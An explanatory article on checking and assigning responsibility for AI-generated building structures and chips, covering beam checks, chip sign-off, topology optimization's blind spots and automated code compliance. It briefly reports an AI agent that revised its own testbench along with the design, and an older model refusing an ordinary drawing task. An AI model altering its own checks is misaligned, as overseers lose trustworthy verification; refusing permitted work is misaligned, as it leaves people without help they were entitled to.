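# Verification and accountability for AI-generated structures and circuits

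## How structures and circuits are designed, checked and approved

Generative design is the use of software to propose the form of an engineered object from stated goals and limits. For a building, the software may choose the size and position of beams, columns and walls, or the shape of a single steel bracket. For a chip, it may write the logic, lay out the wiring, or both. Engineers have checked designs by computer for more than half a century, but until recently people still did most of the designing. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reported that an AI agent turned a 219-word requirements document into the complete layout of a small processor in 12 hours.

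Someone still has to check that an AI-generated structure or circuit meets its requirements, and someone has to be accountable if it does not. The building and chip industries established different ways of doing both long before generative tools arrived, and generated designs now go through the same processes. A floor beam and a small processor illustrate the two approaches.

### A floor beam, from brief to permit

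The brief for a floor beam gives the beam's span, its maximum depth and the floor's use. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2023) works through an example for students in which a beam spans 35 feet (10.7 metres) between two supports and may be at most 18 inches deep. A load is any force that a structure has to resist. This beam has a dead load of 450 pounds per foot, which is the permanent weight of the construction, and a live load of 750 pounds per foot, which is the weight of people and furniture that come and go.

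The building code, meaning the legally adopted rules on loads, strength and detailing, requires the engineer to multiply each load by a safety factor before adding them. Here the load combination is 1.2 times the dead load plus 1.6 times the live load, or 1,740 pounds per foot, compared with 1,200 without the factors.

Structural analysis then converts the loads into demands inside the beam. For an evenly loaded beam on two supports, the bending demand at the middle is the load per foot times the square of the span, divided by eight, which here gives 266,000 pound-feet. Whole frames have no such formula, so engineers use finite element analysis (FEA), which divides the structure into many small pieces to compute stresses and movements. Preparing these models by hand is slow and prone to error, according to *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems*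 (2026), and the work grows quickly with the size of the frame. The results also depend on which effects the engineer includes. In another AISC example, a basic analysis of a small frame gives a sideways movement of 0.181 inch. Adding the effect of gravity on columns that already lean raises it to 0.290 inch, 60 percent more.

The next step is to calculate capacity, the most that the member may carry under the code. AISC picks a steel section 18 inches deep that weighs 50 pounds per foot. Its nominal bending strength is 421,000 pound-feet, and the code subtracts 10 percent as a margin, which leaves 379,000. The utilization ratio is demand divided by capacity, here 0.70. The member fails the check if the ratio is above 1.

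A beam can be strong enough and still sag too much, so engineers also check its stiffness, or resistance to bending. In this example, the live load may bend the beam by no more than 1/360 of its span, or 1.17 inches. The chosen section uses about 93 percent of that allowance, a much larger share than it uses of its strength.

A slender piece under compression can also buckle, or suddenly bend sideways, as a plastic ruler does when pressed from both ends. When a beam sags, its top edge is in compression. The floor normally holds that edge in place, but without support it can swing sideways and twist the beam well before the steel reaches its full strength. AISC calculates the capacity of the same beam for three arrangements of bracing, and the last row of the table extends its formula to a beam braced only at its ends.

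| Where bracing holds the beam | Bending capacity (pound-feet) | Utilization ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Along the whole span | 379,000 | 0.70 |
| At the ends and two points between | 304,000 | 0.88 |
| At the ends and the midpoint | 288,000 | 0.92 |
| At the ends only | 94,000 | 2.8 |

The steel, span and loads are the same in all four rows. A program that models the floor as a continuous brace will give 0.70 whether or not the builder fixes the floor to the beam.

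On a real project, the engineer repeats this work for shear, columns, connections and the sway of the whole frame. AISC's full set of worked examples, which covers only steel, has 169 problems over 1,054 pages. The engineer puts the results into drawings and calculations, which go to the local authority with the application for a building permit.

In the United States, each state has its own procedure. Virginia's is in *Section 109 Construction documents* of the Virginia Administrative Code. The documents must include structural detail, such as computations and stress diagrams, if the building official (the local officer who enforces the code) thinks it necessary. The licensed professional responsible for the design must seal every engineered document, including computations.

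The seal ties the design to one person, the engineer of record. O'Beirne (2024) explains in *Responsible Charge an Essential Concept for Design Professionals* that "engineer of record" usually means the engineer in "responsible charge", the one who controlled the work. The firm keeps the contractual liability, but the engineer who seals the design also carries professional liability, possibly towards members of the public. Publishers of reference material try to avoid liability. AISC warns readers not to rely on its examples unless a licensed professional has examined them, and assigns all liability to whoever uses them.

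The official then examines the documents, or has someone else do it, and must give written reasons if the documents do not comply. Documents that comply are stamped "Approved". The department keeps one set in its records, and another stays at the building site. The review does not repeat the design work. Virginia's officials may accept a report from an approved outside reviewer, and they need not repeat the technical review of a house if they have already approved identical documents in the same locality under the same edition of the code.

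### A small chip, from specification to manufacture

A chip also starts from a written brief, the specification. In *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent took a small processor from specification to finished layout with no human help after the start. The agent went through the same stages as a human team, so the project also illustrates how chips are usually designed.

The designer first writes register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in the language Verilog. The code describes what the chip does in each clock cycle, one beat of the signal that keeps its parts in step. The designer, or more often a colleague, also writes a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulation of the circuit and compares the outputs with the expected ones. One of Wang and colleagues' smaller trials produced the sort of error that checking is meant to catch. Asked for a circuit to add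 two 64-bit numbers, the agent cut each number into four slices, added the matching slices, and then summed the results without regard to place value. In decimal, this is like adding 23 and 45, getting 6 and 8, and reporting 14. The circuit failed its check and the agent rewrote it.

A testbench catches only the errors that its inputs trigger. Two 64-bit numbers have about 3 × 10³⁸ possible combinations, too many to simulate, so engineers have to choose which ones to test. It also matters who chooses them. In the processor project, the agent responded to repeated mismatches at the chip's input and output pins by changing the boot program, the processor logic and the testbench, so it was revising both the design and its test.

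Some teams also load the RTL code onto an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable logic. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a human set the goals and approved the work while agents wrote the processor code. The agents' recorded activity consisted of 115 simulations, 40 FPGA builds and 4 runs on the physical board, which suggests how much more checking happens in simulation than on hardware.

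Software then translates the RTL code into a network of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits, places the cells on the silicon and draws the wires between them. Wang and colleagues' processor has 224,181 working cells on 5.42 square millimetres. The first attempt at detailed wiring broke the factory's geometric rules in 82,385 places, and the wiring program reduced the violations to zero in seven passes.

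The final checks before manufacture are called sign-off. One confirms that the factory can make the shapes in the layout, another compares the layout with the intended circuit, and a timing analysis confirms that every signal arrives before the next clock beat. Wang and colleagues' design passed all of them, and its slowest path finished almost 24 nanoseconds before the end of the 40-nanosecond clock cycle at the target speed. But these checks concern the translation from RTL code to layout, so if the RTL code describes the wrong behaviour, a faithful layout of it will still pass.

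After sign-off, the firm sends the layout to a factory, a step called tape-out, and tests the chips that come back. If the chips have a fault that software cannot work around, the firm must pay for another round of manufacturing, called a respin. Respins are common enough that industry surveys count them. Nobody has yet manufactured the ChipOmni processor, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only testing a manufactured chip can confirm that the design works.

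### What a second attempt costs

A building is normally constructed only once, so there is no trial version before people move in. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with software, where a programmer can undo a mistake within seconds. Chips fall somewhere in between. A firm can test the first batch, discard it and try again, but *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes the path to manufacture as extremely expensive and slow, so firms have a strong incentive to find errors in simulation.

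Chips and buildings also differ in who is responsible for the design. Usually no licensed engineer seals a chip, and no public official reviews its layout before manufacturing starts. The buyer relies on the firm's own procedures, on contracts and, in fields such as cars and medical devices, on industry safety standards. For a building, the law requires a named person to take responsibility for the design and a public authority to review it, so it is much clearer who is at fault if something goes wrong. Hardly anyone tests a finished building frame under its full design load, whereas chips get far more testing before use.

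### Three kinds of generative design tool

Optimizers are the oldest of these tools. The engineer specifies a measure to improve and limits to meet, and the program searches for the best design within those limits. Structural engineers have long chosen member sizes with genetic algorithms, which combine and select candidate designs over many rounds. Topology optimization finds where to put material in a given space to get the best value of a stated measure, usually stiffness. The program that wired the ChipOmni processor is also an optimizer. An optimizer reliably accounts for what the engineer specified, but for nothing else, so if nobody enters a limit on buckling, the search will not apply one.

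Researchers have trained neural networks on past designs to lay out the shear walls that brace apartment blocks against earthquakes, place components on a chip, or propose shapes for radio-frequency parts. These models quickly produce layouts that look plausible because they resemble ones engineers have drawn before. A layout can resemble past designs and still be too weak, so some research groups have added physical calculations to the training. Jiang and colleagues point out that these models also cannot read a brief in ordinary language.

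Language-model agents can take a written request, plan the work, write code, run engineering programs and revise the design when a program returns an error. ChipOmni is one example, and other agents now build and run finite element models of entire frames. These agents are flexible, but the model's account of its work is only text, which can be fluent but wrong.

In practice the categories are merging. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), language agents interpret the request and run topology-optimization software, which does the mathematics. Commercial tools are also being combined. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the main suppliers of chip-design software, all sell agents, and that the older tools still check their work. Trust in a combined system should probably depend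 more on which part can reject a design than on which part proposes it.

### A test on house drawings

AI has improved very quickly at producing construction drawings, a task that software long did badly. In October 2026, the architect Stephen Gallagher asked 13 AI models to produce a complete set of drawings for a simple house (*AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*, 2026). Each model received the same prompt, Gallagher's rough sketches and, as a reference, a drawing set for a different house. The models did not use computer-aided design software.

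The oldest model, Claude Opus 3 from 2024, refused the task. Most models from 2025 and early 2026 drew simple, cartoonish sheets, and none released before September 2026 drew the floor plans without significant errors in the basic layout. Only Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, drew the roof's two different slopes correctly, though its first draft had mistakes at the roof's edges. Gallagher sent written comments and two rounds of marked-up corrections, as a senior architect would for a junior, and judged the result good enough to obtain a building permit.

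Opus 5.5 also received the most feedback, and the weakest models received none, so the finished sets are not directly comparable. The ranking probably still holds, since Opus 5.5 got the extra feedback because its first draft was already the best. The permit claim is weaker, because it was Gallagher's own judgment and no building official reviewed the drawings.

Gallagher's test also checked only whether the architectural plans, elevations and details were correct and professionally drawn, not whether the house would stand up. This gap can matter more for houses than for larger buildings, because a licensed designer may never see the drawings. The 2024 International Residential Code, a model code for houses that Butler quotes in *AIBD 7*, requires a licensed professional to prepare the documents only where state law does.

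Gallagher, who has worked in the building industry since the 2000s, caught the faulty roof edges because they looked wrong. But a beam without bracing can look exactly like one with it. How would anyone know that a generated design is wrong, and who is responsible for it if nobody notices?

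## How topology optimization shapes a part, and what it leaves out

Topology optimization is a useful place to look for unnoticed errors because the entire problem fits in a few lines of mathematics. A danger missing from those lines has no effect on the search, and the finished shape doesn't show that it was left out.

### The density method step by step

The most widely used method is SIMP (solid isotropic material with penalization), which dates from the late 1980s. *Physics-Informed Transformer for Real-Time High-Fidelity Topology Optimization* (Lutheran, Das and Tabarraei, 2026) gives its standard form. The program divides the space available for the part into a mesh of small elements and assigns each one a density x, from 0 for empty to 1 for solid. It usually starts with the same density everywhere. One example in *STORX* (Mirzendehdel and Suresh, 2026) is a cantilever, a beam held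 at one end only, with 3,200 elements. Material may fill half of the space, so the starting density is 0.5.

Each density then determines how stiff its element is:

E = Emin + x^p (E0 − Emin)

Here E0 is the stiffness of the solid material, Emin is a tiny value that keeps the equations solvable where elements are empty, and p is the penalty, usually 3. An element with a density of 0.5 uses half the material of a solid element but has only about 0.5³ = 12.5 percent of its stiffness. Two such elements side by side use as much material as one solid element and one empty one, but they are only a quarter as stiff. The search therefore moves towards elements that are nearly solid or nearly empty, which is what a manufacturer needs. Applying the full penalty early on can lock in a poor layout, so many programs raise p gradually. In one of Mirzendehdel and Suresh's examples, it rises from 2 to 3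 in steps of 0.05.

Next, finite element analysis computes how far every point moves under the loads. From those movements the program calculates the compliance, which for a single load is the load multiplied by the distance that the loaded point moves. A load of 10 kilonewtons (kN) that moves its point by 2 millimetres gives a compliance of 20 newton-metres. Low compliance means a stiff structure. In full, the problem is:

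Minimize C(x) = uᵀK(x)u, subject to K(x)u = f, V(x)/V0 ≤ the volume limit, and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 in every element.

K is the stiffness of the whole mesh, u the movements, f the loads and V(x)/V0 the share of the space that material fills.

The program then works out each element's sensitivity, meaning how much the compliance would change if that element became slightly denser:

∂C/∂x = −p x^(p−1) (E0 − Emin) uₑᵀk₀uₑ

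The last group of terms measures how much the element deforms, so elements that deform a lot have large sensitivities. The sign is negative because extra material makes the structure stiffer. The penalty contributes the factor 3x², which is 2.43 at a density of 0.9 but only 0.03 at 0.1, so for the same deformation, dense elements tend to gain material and faint ones to lose it. A single analysis gives the sensitivities of all the elements, which is why the method can handle a million of them.

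After a smoothing step called filtering, the program updates the densities. A common rule, the optimality criteria method, divides each density's sensitivity (without the minus sign) by a common number, takes the square root, and multiplies the density by the result. The program adjusts the common number until the total material meets the limit, and it caps how much any density can change in one round. Then it analyses the new layout and repeats the process until the densities stop changing.

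A full run takes 200 to 500 rounds, according to *Optimize Any Topology* (Heyrani Nobari, Picard and colleagues, 2025). Three-dimensional runs in *OAT3D* (Chen, Thiamchaiboonthawee and colleagues, 2026) averaged 124 rounds and 55 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, for meshes of up to about a million elements. A different starting point can lead to a different shape, so the result is a good design but not provably the best one. Language-model agents that set up these runs can make mistakes. The agent in *Agent4FreeFem* (2026), for example, at first entered the wrong dimensions for a shear wall.

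### Checkerboards, mesh effects and grey elements

Without the filter, the program often returns areas where solid and empty elements alternate in a checkerboard pattern. In a real part, the solid squares would be joined only at their corners. Mirzendehdel and Suresh explain that the simple four-cornered elements in most meshes overestimate how stiff the pattern is, so the optimizer favors it because of an error in its own analysis. In the test beam in *Checkerboard Problem to Topology Optimization of Continuum Structures* (2013), the pattern appeared where shear stress was high.

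The density filter replaces each element's density with a weighted average of the densities around it. The weight is largest for the element itself and falls steadily to zero at a chosen radius, which is 1.5 elements in the cantilever example. Under the filter, a solid element surrounded by empty ones gets an intermediate density, and the penalty then removes most of its stiffness, so the checkerboard no longer has an advantage.

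Results can also change with the mesh. If the elements are half as wide, the program can replace one thick bar with several thin ones, which is usually a little stiffer, and a finer mesh would allow thinner bars still. A filter prevents this if its radius is a fixed length, such as 20 millimetres. If the radius is a fixed number of elements, the smallest possible bar shrinks along with the mesh. The filter in the 2013 test still gave different shapes on different meshes. (Mesh convergence, a separate matter for physical checking, concerns how accurately a mesh predicts the stress in a shape that is already settled.)

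Filtering also blurs the edges of the part, leaving a border of grey, partly dense elements. Many programs therefore add a projection, a smooth function that pushes densities toward 0 or 1. With a typical threshold of 0.5 and a sharpness setting of 8, a density of 0.6 becomes 0.83 and a density of 0.4 becomes 0.17. At the end, the engineer still has to choose a cut-off above which an element counts as solid. Yang and Wang (2026) point out in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* that this rounding can add material and make a design look stiffer than the optimization alone would justify.

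### What the basic problem leaves out

The remedies above make the result cleaner, but the optimization still finds the stiffest layout for the given loads and amount of material. This can leave out a lot, as the example of a strut shows.

Suppose a steel strut 3 metres long has to carry 100 kN in compression, roughly the weight of 10 tonnes, and the permitted stress is 200 megapascals (MPa), or 200 newtons per square millimetre. Dividing the load by the stress gives a cross-section of 500 mm², or a solid square bar about 22 millimetres wide. Its utilization ratio for stress is exactly 1, so it passes.

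The bar would buckle well below that load. A straight bar with pinned ends, which are free to rotate, buckles at a load of π²EI/L², where E is the stiffness of steel (about 200,000 MPa), L is the bar's length, and I measures how far the material lies from the centre of the cross-section. For a solid square section of area A, I is A²/12, or about 20,800 mm⁴ here. The bar would therefore buckle at about 4.6 kN, less than a twentieth of the load it has to carry.

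A solid square bar would need to be 48 millimetres wide to carry 100 kN without buckling, which takes 4.7 times as much steel as the original 22-millimetre bar, before any safety margin. A square tube 76 millimetres wide with walls 1.7 millimetres thick could carry the load with almost the same amount of steel as the original. A tube and a solid bar of equal area have the same compliance, because the amount a strut shortens depends on its area and not on how the area is arranged. Reversing every load also leaves compliance unchanged, although a bar in tension cannot buckle this way, so the 22-millimetre bar would be adequate.

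Researchers have developed formulations that include buckling. In each round the program must also find the load at which the structure first becomes unstable. This takes much longer than the ordinary analysis, and nearly empty elements can produce false buckling results that the program has to suppress. Mirzendehdel and Suresh list buckling among the subjects that recent teaching programs cover, so the option exists, but an engineer has to choose it.

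Peak stress is easy to miss because compliance adds up the deformation of the whole part, so a small overloaded spot barely affects the total. Mirzendehdel and Suresh optimized the same L-shaped bracket by several methods, and four of their results for a load at mid-height are below.

| Method | Compliance (newton-metres) | Largest movement (mm) | Peak stress (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density method (SIMP) | 21.7 | 0.242 | 23 |
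| Level-set method, which moves the part's boundary | 19.7 | 0.221 | 36 |
| Pareto tracing, which re-optimizes as it removes material | 19.2 | 0.216 | 20 |
| Evolutionary removal, which deletes elements permanently | 21.2 | 0.320 | 490 |

Evolutionary removal did slightly better than SIMP on the measure the programs were minimizing, but its peak stress was 21 times higher. For comparison, ordinary structural steel begins to deform permanently at about 250 to 355 MPa. With the load at the top of the bracket, the same method gave a peak of only 8 MPa. The large movement suggests that the problem was a small, poorly attached piece of material rather than a generally weak bracket, but a crack could still start there.

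A program can limit stress instead, but the point of maximum stress jumps from one element to another as the design changes, so the maximum does not vary smoothly with the design. *Maximum stress minimization via data-driven multifidelity topology design* (2024) explains that gradient-based methods must therefore solve an approximate version of the problem. The engineer still has to check the true peak afterwards. Fatigue is harder to limit. Repeated loading can crack steel at stresses far below its static strength, so a fatigue limit also requires a forecast of how often each load will occur.

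The basic problem also has only one set of loads, so a bracket optimized for a downward force may have almost nothing to resist a sideways one. Designers usually address this by minimizing the average compliance over a list of load cases. Mirzendehdel and Suresh do this for a cantilever with an upward load of 200 kN in one case and a downward load of 100 kN in the other. Extra cases add fairly little computation, but a part with a low average can still perform poorly in one case. The list also has to be complete, and for a building it includes many load combinations.

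When material is limited, the stiffest design often has few members, all of them necessary, so it may collapse if a vehicle knocks one out. Fail-safe formulations account for this by repeating the analysis with one damaged zone removed at a time. With 50 possible zones, each round of optimization requires about 50 extra analyses, and designs that can survive the damage usually need more material.

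Connections and manufacturing rules have been easier to add. The analysis treats supports and loads as perfect attachments, with no bolts or welds, so the optimizer may remove material that a bolt needs unless the engineer marks regions that must stay solid. When Mirzendehdel and Suresh did this around the circular holes of a small gripper, its compliance rose only from 0.32 to 0.33 of the reference value. The filter already sets a minimum thickness, and other rules can impose symmetry. Chen and colleagues list rules for casting, welded assemblies and sheet metal as future work for their trained model, and its training shapes also have no regions that must stay solid.

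### Generators trained on finished designs

Conventional optimization starts again for every new problem. Neural networks trained on finished shapes instead generate a new shape directly from the loads, supports and volume limit. Early versions were often generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces shapes and another learns to distinguish them from the training examples. Many later ones are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps until a shape remains. The training shapes usually come from SIMP or a similar program that minimizes compliance, so even a network that reproduced them perfectly would still leave out the factors described above, including buckling.

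Early generators often failed to produce a single connected object. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Topology Optimization*, Mazé and Ahmed (2022) tested 1,800 problems and found floating material (pieces attached to nothing) in 46.8 percent of the shapes from an adversarial network and 5.5 percent of those from their diffusion model. They also explained that training a network to match images pixel by pixel is risky because two shapes can differ in only a few pixels and still behave very differently if those pixels are at a critical place, such as a support.

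Floating material is still a problem in 2026, but programs can often find and remove it. Lutheran and colleagues' best model left floating pieces in 6.6 percent of 500 test shapes, and a clean-up step reduced this to 0.8 percent. The clean-up did not change the share of designs with compliance more than 30 percent off the reference, which stayed at 2.2 percent. For loads that vary over time, the most accurate version left floating pieces in 48 percent of its shapes. The model also performed poorly on volume limits outside its training range, and used more material than allowed when the limit was below 30 percent.

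Some methods reject bad shapes before simulating them. *Computationally Efficient Data-Driven Topology Design Independent from High-Infoentropy Initial Dataset* (2026) describes one that discards designs with isolated pieces or very thin features. *Censored Sampling for Topology Design* (2025) notes that software has more difficulty detecting barely attached parts than isolated ones, and its method relies on people to label examples.

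Most failures in recent tests are harder to see than either. Heyrani Nobari and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 2.2 million optimized two-dimensional shapes and tested it on problems with random loads, supports and proportions. They counted a design as a failure if its compliance was more than twice that of the conventionally optimized one. By this standard, 39 percent of single outputs failed, and 16 percent still failed after ten rounds of conventional optimization. One failed design looks almost identical to the correct one but has slightly misplaced material at the supports.

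In a November 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues extended the approach to three dimensions with 501,865 training shapes. They used the same limit on compliance and also counted a design as a failure if the analysis could not solve it or if it exceeded the volume limit by more than 10 percentage points. The table gives their results on 2,000 test problems. The average times include evaluating the designs.

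| Procedure | Designs that fail | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One generated design | 42.4% | 2.9 |
| Better of two designs | 34.8% | 5.8 |
| Better of two, then 5 rounds of optimization | 18.4% | 10.9 |
| Better of two, then 10 rounds | 6.5% | 15.0 |
| Better of two, then 15 rounds | 3.4% | 19.2 |
| Full conventional optimization | (reference) | 54.9 |

Generating 32 designs and keeping the best still left 19.9 percent failing. In roughly nine out of ten failures, the shape carried at least 90 percent of the load to the supports but was much too flexible. A check that all the pieces connect would pass nearly all of these designs, but one finite element analysis with a sensible limit on movement could reject them.

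Failure rates also depended heavily on the problem. The rate was 12.8 percent for designs with a single loaded point and 64.7 percent for those with seven or more loaded regions. It was 25 percent when material could fill 20 to 30 percent of the space and 72 percent when it could fill only 5 to 10 percent. This is discouraging for buildings, since a frame typically takes up a small part of the building's volume and carries loads at many points.

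Published averages can make generators look more reliable than they are. *TopoMamba* (2026) reports an average compliance error of 0.17 percent after ten rounds of optimization, but the average excludes any design with an error above 1,000 percent, which the paper describes as common practice. The figure is informative about designs that work, but anyone planning to use the tool also needs to know how many designs were excluded.

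The speed advantage also shrinks when the designs have to be good. Yang and Wang tested Heyrani Nobari and colleagues' model against an efficient version of conventional optimization. The original timings implied that the model was 134 times faster on a grid of 256 by 256 elements. When Yang and Wang stopped the conventional program as soon as its design was as stiff as the generated one, the model was only 1.5 to 3.5 times faster. They picked the stopping point after the runs, which favours the conventional program, but Chen and colleagues also report a large drop for their own model. It is 45 times faster at producing a raw, unchecked shape and 3.65 times faster once they include evaluation and ten rounds of repair.

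Generators of shear-wall layouts learn from engineers' past drawings instead. According to *DDIM sampling for Generative AIBIM, a faster intelligent structural design framework* (2024), researchers moved from ordinary neural networks to adversarial ones, beginning with StructGAN, and then to diffusion models that take account of the building's height and the expected strength of earthquakes. The drawings reflect practical needs that a compliance calculation ignores, such as leaving room for doors, but they do not record why each wall is there. Researchers often score a generated layout by how much it overlaps with an engineer's, a measure with the same weakness as matching pixels. Leaving out one wall near a corner hardly changes the overlap, but it could allow the building to twist in an earthquake.

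### From density map to finished part

A workshop cannot make a part directly from even a good density map. Mirzendehdel and Suresh printed five versions of their gripper in plastic. Their software turned each density map into a solid outline and exported it as a drawing and then as a closed surface for the printer. This works for a small printed part because a printer can make almost any outline.

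Airbus used topology optimization to design ribs in the leading edge of the wing of the A380, an airliner that European and American regulators certified in 2006. The engineers used the optimizer's shape as a guide to where the load should travel, and redrew it as ribs that they could manufacture and inspect. They then optimized the dimensions of the redrawn ribs, with limits on stress and buckling. Redrawing changes the thickness of members and the shape of joints, so the compliance calculated for the original density map no longer applied, and the engineers had to analyse the new shape separately.

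## Checking a generated structure against the building code

A generated part with a buildable shape still has to meet the building code. Most of this check is arithmetic, which software does reliably. Errors are more likely in the earlier steps, when an engineer or a program chooses the loads, the edition of the code and the clauses that apply.

### Limit states and load combinations

Codes organise the check around limit states, the conditions beyond which a structure no longer meets its design criteria. BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002), the British edition of EN 1990, the basis for the other European structural codes, defines two kinds. Ultimate limit states are collapse and similar failures. Serviceability limit states are conditions in which the structure stands but is no longer fit for use, for example because a floor sags too far. Strength checks use the factored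 loads, while sag checks generally use unfactored loads.

Suppose a beam spans 8 metres, carries a dead load of 10 kN per metre and a live load of 15 kN per metre, and has a bending capacity of 240 kNm. Without safety factors the load is 25 kN per metre and the bending demand, by the same formula as for the 35-foot floor beam, is 200 kNm, so the utilization ratio is 0.83 and the beam passes. With 1.2 times the dead load plus 1.6 times the live load, the load is 36 kN per metre and the demand is 288 kNm. The ratio is now 1.20 and the beam fails. The arithmetic is right both times. (The usual Eurocode factors, 1.35 and 1.5, also give 36 kN per metre.)

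This mistake is easy to make because one accepted method does use loads without factors. The International Building Code (IBC) is the model code that US states and cities adopt, often with changes. Section 1605 of the 2024 edition, as reproduced in the California Division of the State Architect's *Initial Express Terms* (2024), refers engineers to ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard on loads. That standard has one list of load combinations for strength design and another for allowable stress design. For dead and live load, allowable stress design adds the loads without factors but reduces the capacity much more. For a steel beam of this kind, it divides the nominal strength by 1.67, whereas strength design reduces it by only 10 percent. If 240 kNm is the capacity after the 10 percent reduction, the nominal strength is 267 kNm and the allowable strength is 160 kNm.

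| Load used | Demand (kNm) | Capacity used (kNm) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength design: factored loads, strength capacity | 288 | 240 | 1.20 |
| Allowable stress design: plain loads, allowable capacity | 200 | 160 | 1.25 |
| Mixture: plain loads, strength capacity | 200 | 240 | 0.83 |

The beam fails under both methods and passes only when the program takes the demand from one and the capacity from the other. Engineers make similar errors. The IBC used to print its own versions of the load combinations alongside those in ASCE 7. *Changes to load combinations in Section 1605 of the 2021 IBC* quotes a proposal to delete the IBC versions to reduce the mistakes many engineers were making with the allowable stress combinations.

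A full check runs many load combinations because different ones govern different members. One combination in ASCE 7 counts only 90 percent of the dead load, because a building's weight helps hold it down when wind lifts the roof. Optimizers that reduce material also reduce weight, so this combination may matter more for a generated roof than for a conventional one.

Codes also contain detailing rules, which govern how the pieces fit together. They set the minimum distance between bolts, the thickness of concrete that protects reinforcing bars from rust, and how far a bar must extend into the concrete to grip it. The strength formulas rely on these rules being followed. A bar that is too short will pull out before it reaches its calculated strength, so a beam can have a good utilization ratio and still be unsafe.

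### Which clauses a computer can check

Automated checkers usually work on a building information model (BIM), a digital model in which each wall, door or beam is an object with recorded properties. *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling* (Madireddy, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes four steps: people translate the clauses into rules and prepare the model, then the program applies the rules and reports the violations. Programmers write the rules by hand in older commercial tools such as Solibri, which checks accessibility and escape routes, and SMARTreview, whose reports some city permit departments accept.

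The easiest clauses to check compare one recorded property with one number, such as the requirement that a stairway be at least 36 inches wide. Others need a calculation first. The office ventilation rule in Madireddy and colleagues' study requires 5 cubic feet of air per minute for each person plus 0.06 for each square foot of floor, so the program needs the number of occupants, which the building model may not include. Load combinations and utilization ratios can also be calculated, provided the program has data on how the floor holds the beam in place.

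Other clauses need judgement. Section 1604.4 of the IBC requires "a rational analysis in accordance with well-established principles of mechanics" and a complete load path, meaning an unbroken route from every load to the parts that resist it. A program can search a model for beams that connect to nothing, but it's much harder to write a rule that decides whether a connection can transfer a sideways force, or whether an analysis is rational. Clauses on fire safety are often vague too, and performance-based rules, which specify a result but not the method, tend to need a person to interpret them.

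Sorting the clauses is therefore a separate task. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (Shi, Dang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a language model that other researchers trained to filter out clauses that a computer cannot interpret. The filter helps only if someone then reads the clauses it removes.

Even a perfect rule needs a complete and correctly labelled model. A rule about bedrooms will skip any bedroom that the designer has not labelled as one. Users of commercial tools often have to fill gaps in the model and correct labels before a check can start, which is slow and can introduce new errors.

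Automated code checking works best on narrow subjects. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier system that extracted rules from the concrete chapter of the 2009 International Building Code and applied them to building data. It found 98.7 percent of the violations, and 87.6 percent of the violations it reported were real. The missed violations matter more than the false alarms, because a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in a minute or two, but nobody will look for a violation that the program missed.

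### Language models as readers of the code

Writing rules by hand is slow, and codes change every few years. Researchers have therefore asked language models to read the clauses and write the rules. Madireddy and colleagues gave language models 12 rules, mostly from the International Residential Code, and had them write short programs that check a building model in Revit, a widely used BIM software package. They compared eight language models on five of the rules, measuring the share of attempts that produced a working program.

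Grok scored 76.7 percent, Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 23.7 and ChatGPT 4.0 scored 13.2, though the last two produced a working program for every rule after corrections. Llama 3.1 and Microsoft Copilot never produced one. Current models write far better code, so these percentages are out of date. They also measure only whether the program ran, not whether it applied the clause correctly, and the paper's own examples contain several mistakes.

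One rule sets a minimum width of 36 inches for the required exit from a house. The program checked all 14 doors in the model and reported nine as violations, seven of them 30 inches wide. But the Residential Code applies this minimum only to the required exit, so most of these reports were probably false. The paper presents the output as a correct result.

Another rule requires at least one room of 120 square feet or more. The Residential Code dropped this requirement in its 2015 edition, and the paper cites the 2021 edition. The program also misapplied the old rule by flagging every room under 120 square feet, although the rule required only one room that large. A third rule limits windows to 25 percent of the wall area, but the section it cites sets a minimum amount of glass. Better coding would not fix any of these errors, because the rules themselves are faulty.

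Shi and colleagues used 732 pairs of clauses and tested programs from a real project on Singapore's drainage, sewerage and fire codes. They first trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, on examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward output that matched the reference program. Reinforcement learning reduced the edits needed to turn the output into the reference by up to 41 percent when counted in words and symbols, and by up to 21 percent when counted in program structure. It also reduced the number of invented elements.

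However, the model wrote only an outline of each program, naming its parts without the working code. Shi and colleagues left that code to human experts because a model that also wrote it would be more likely to invent plausible but wrong code. The comparison also doesn't measure how many buildings the finished rules would check correctly. Some clauses or outlines appear in both the training set and the 68 test pairs, which may inflate the result.

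Neither study tested whether a model could check the strength of a beam or column. Structural clauses are in some ways easier to check, since engineers have already written most of them as formulas. But the clauses often refer to one another, and a capacity formula usually holds only within limits that another clause sets.

### Wrong editions, missed exceptions and missing clauses

A program that mixes editions of the IBC can miscalculate snow loads. Through the 2021 edition, the code's strength combination for snow was 1.2 times the dead load plus 1.6 times the snow load. The 2024 edition lowers the snow factor to 1.0, according to Weyerhaeuser's *ASCE 7-22 Snow Loads in IBC 2024*, a support page from a timber products maker. The snow loads increased because the new maps already give values for strength design, as Structure Magazine's *2024 IBC Significant Structural Changes* explains. For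 an ordinary building, the minimum snow load on a low-sloped roof rose from 20 to 30 pounds per square foot.

| Snow load | Factor | Load in the strength check (pounds per square foot) |
|---|---|---|
| Old (20) | Old (1.6) | 32 |
| New (30) | New (1.0) | 30 |
| Old (20) | New (1.0) | 20 |
| New (30) | Old (1.6) | 48 |

The two consistent rows differ by only 6 percent. Combining the old load with the new factor gives a result that is a third too low, and nothing in the calculation would look odd. A language model is probably prone to this mistake, since most of the worked examples in its training text use the older factor.

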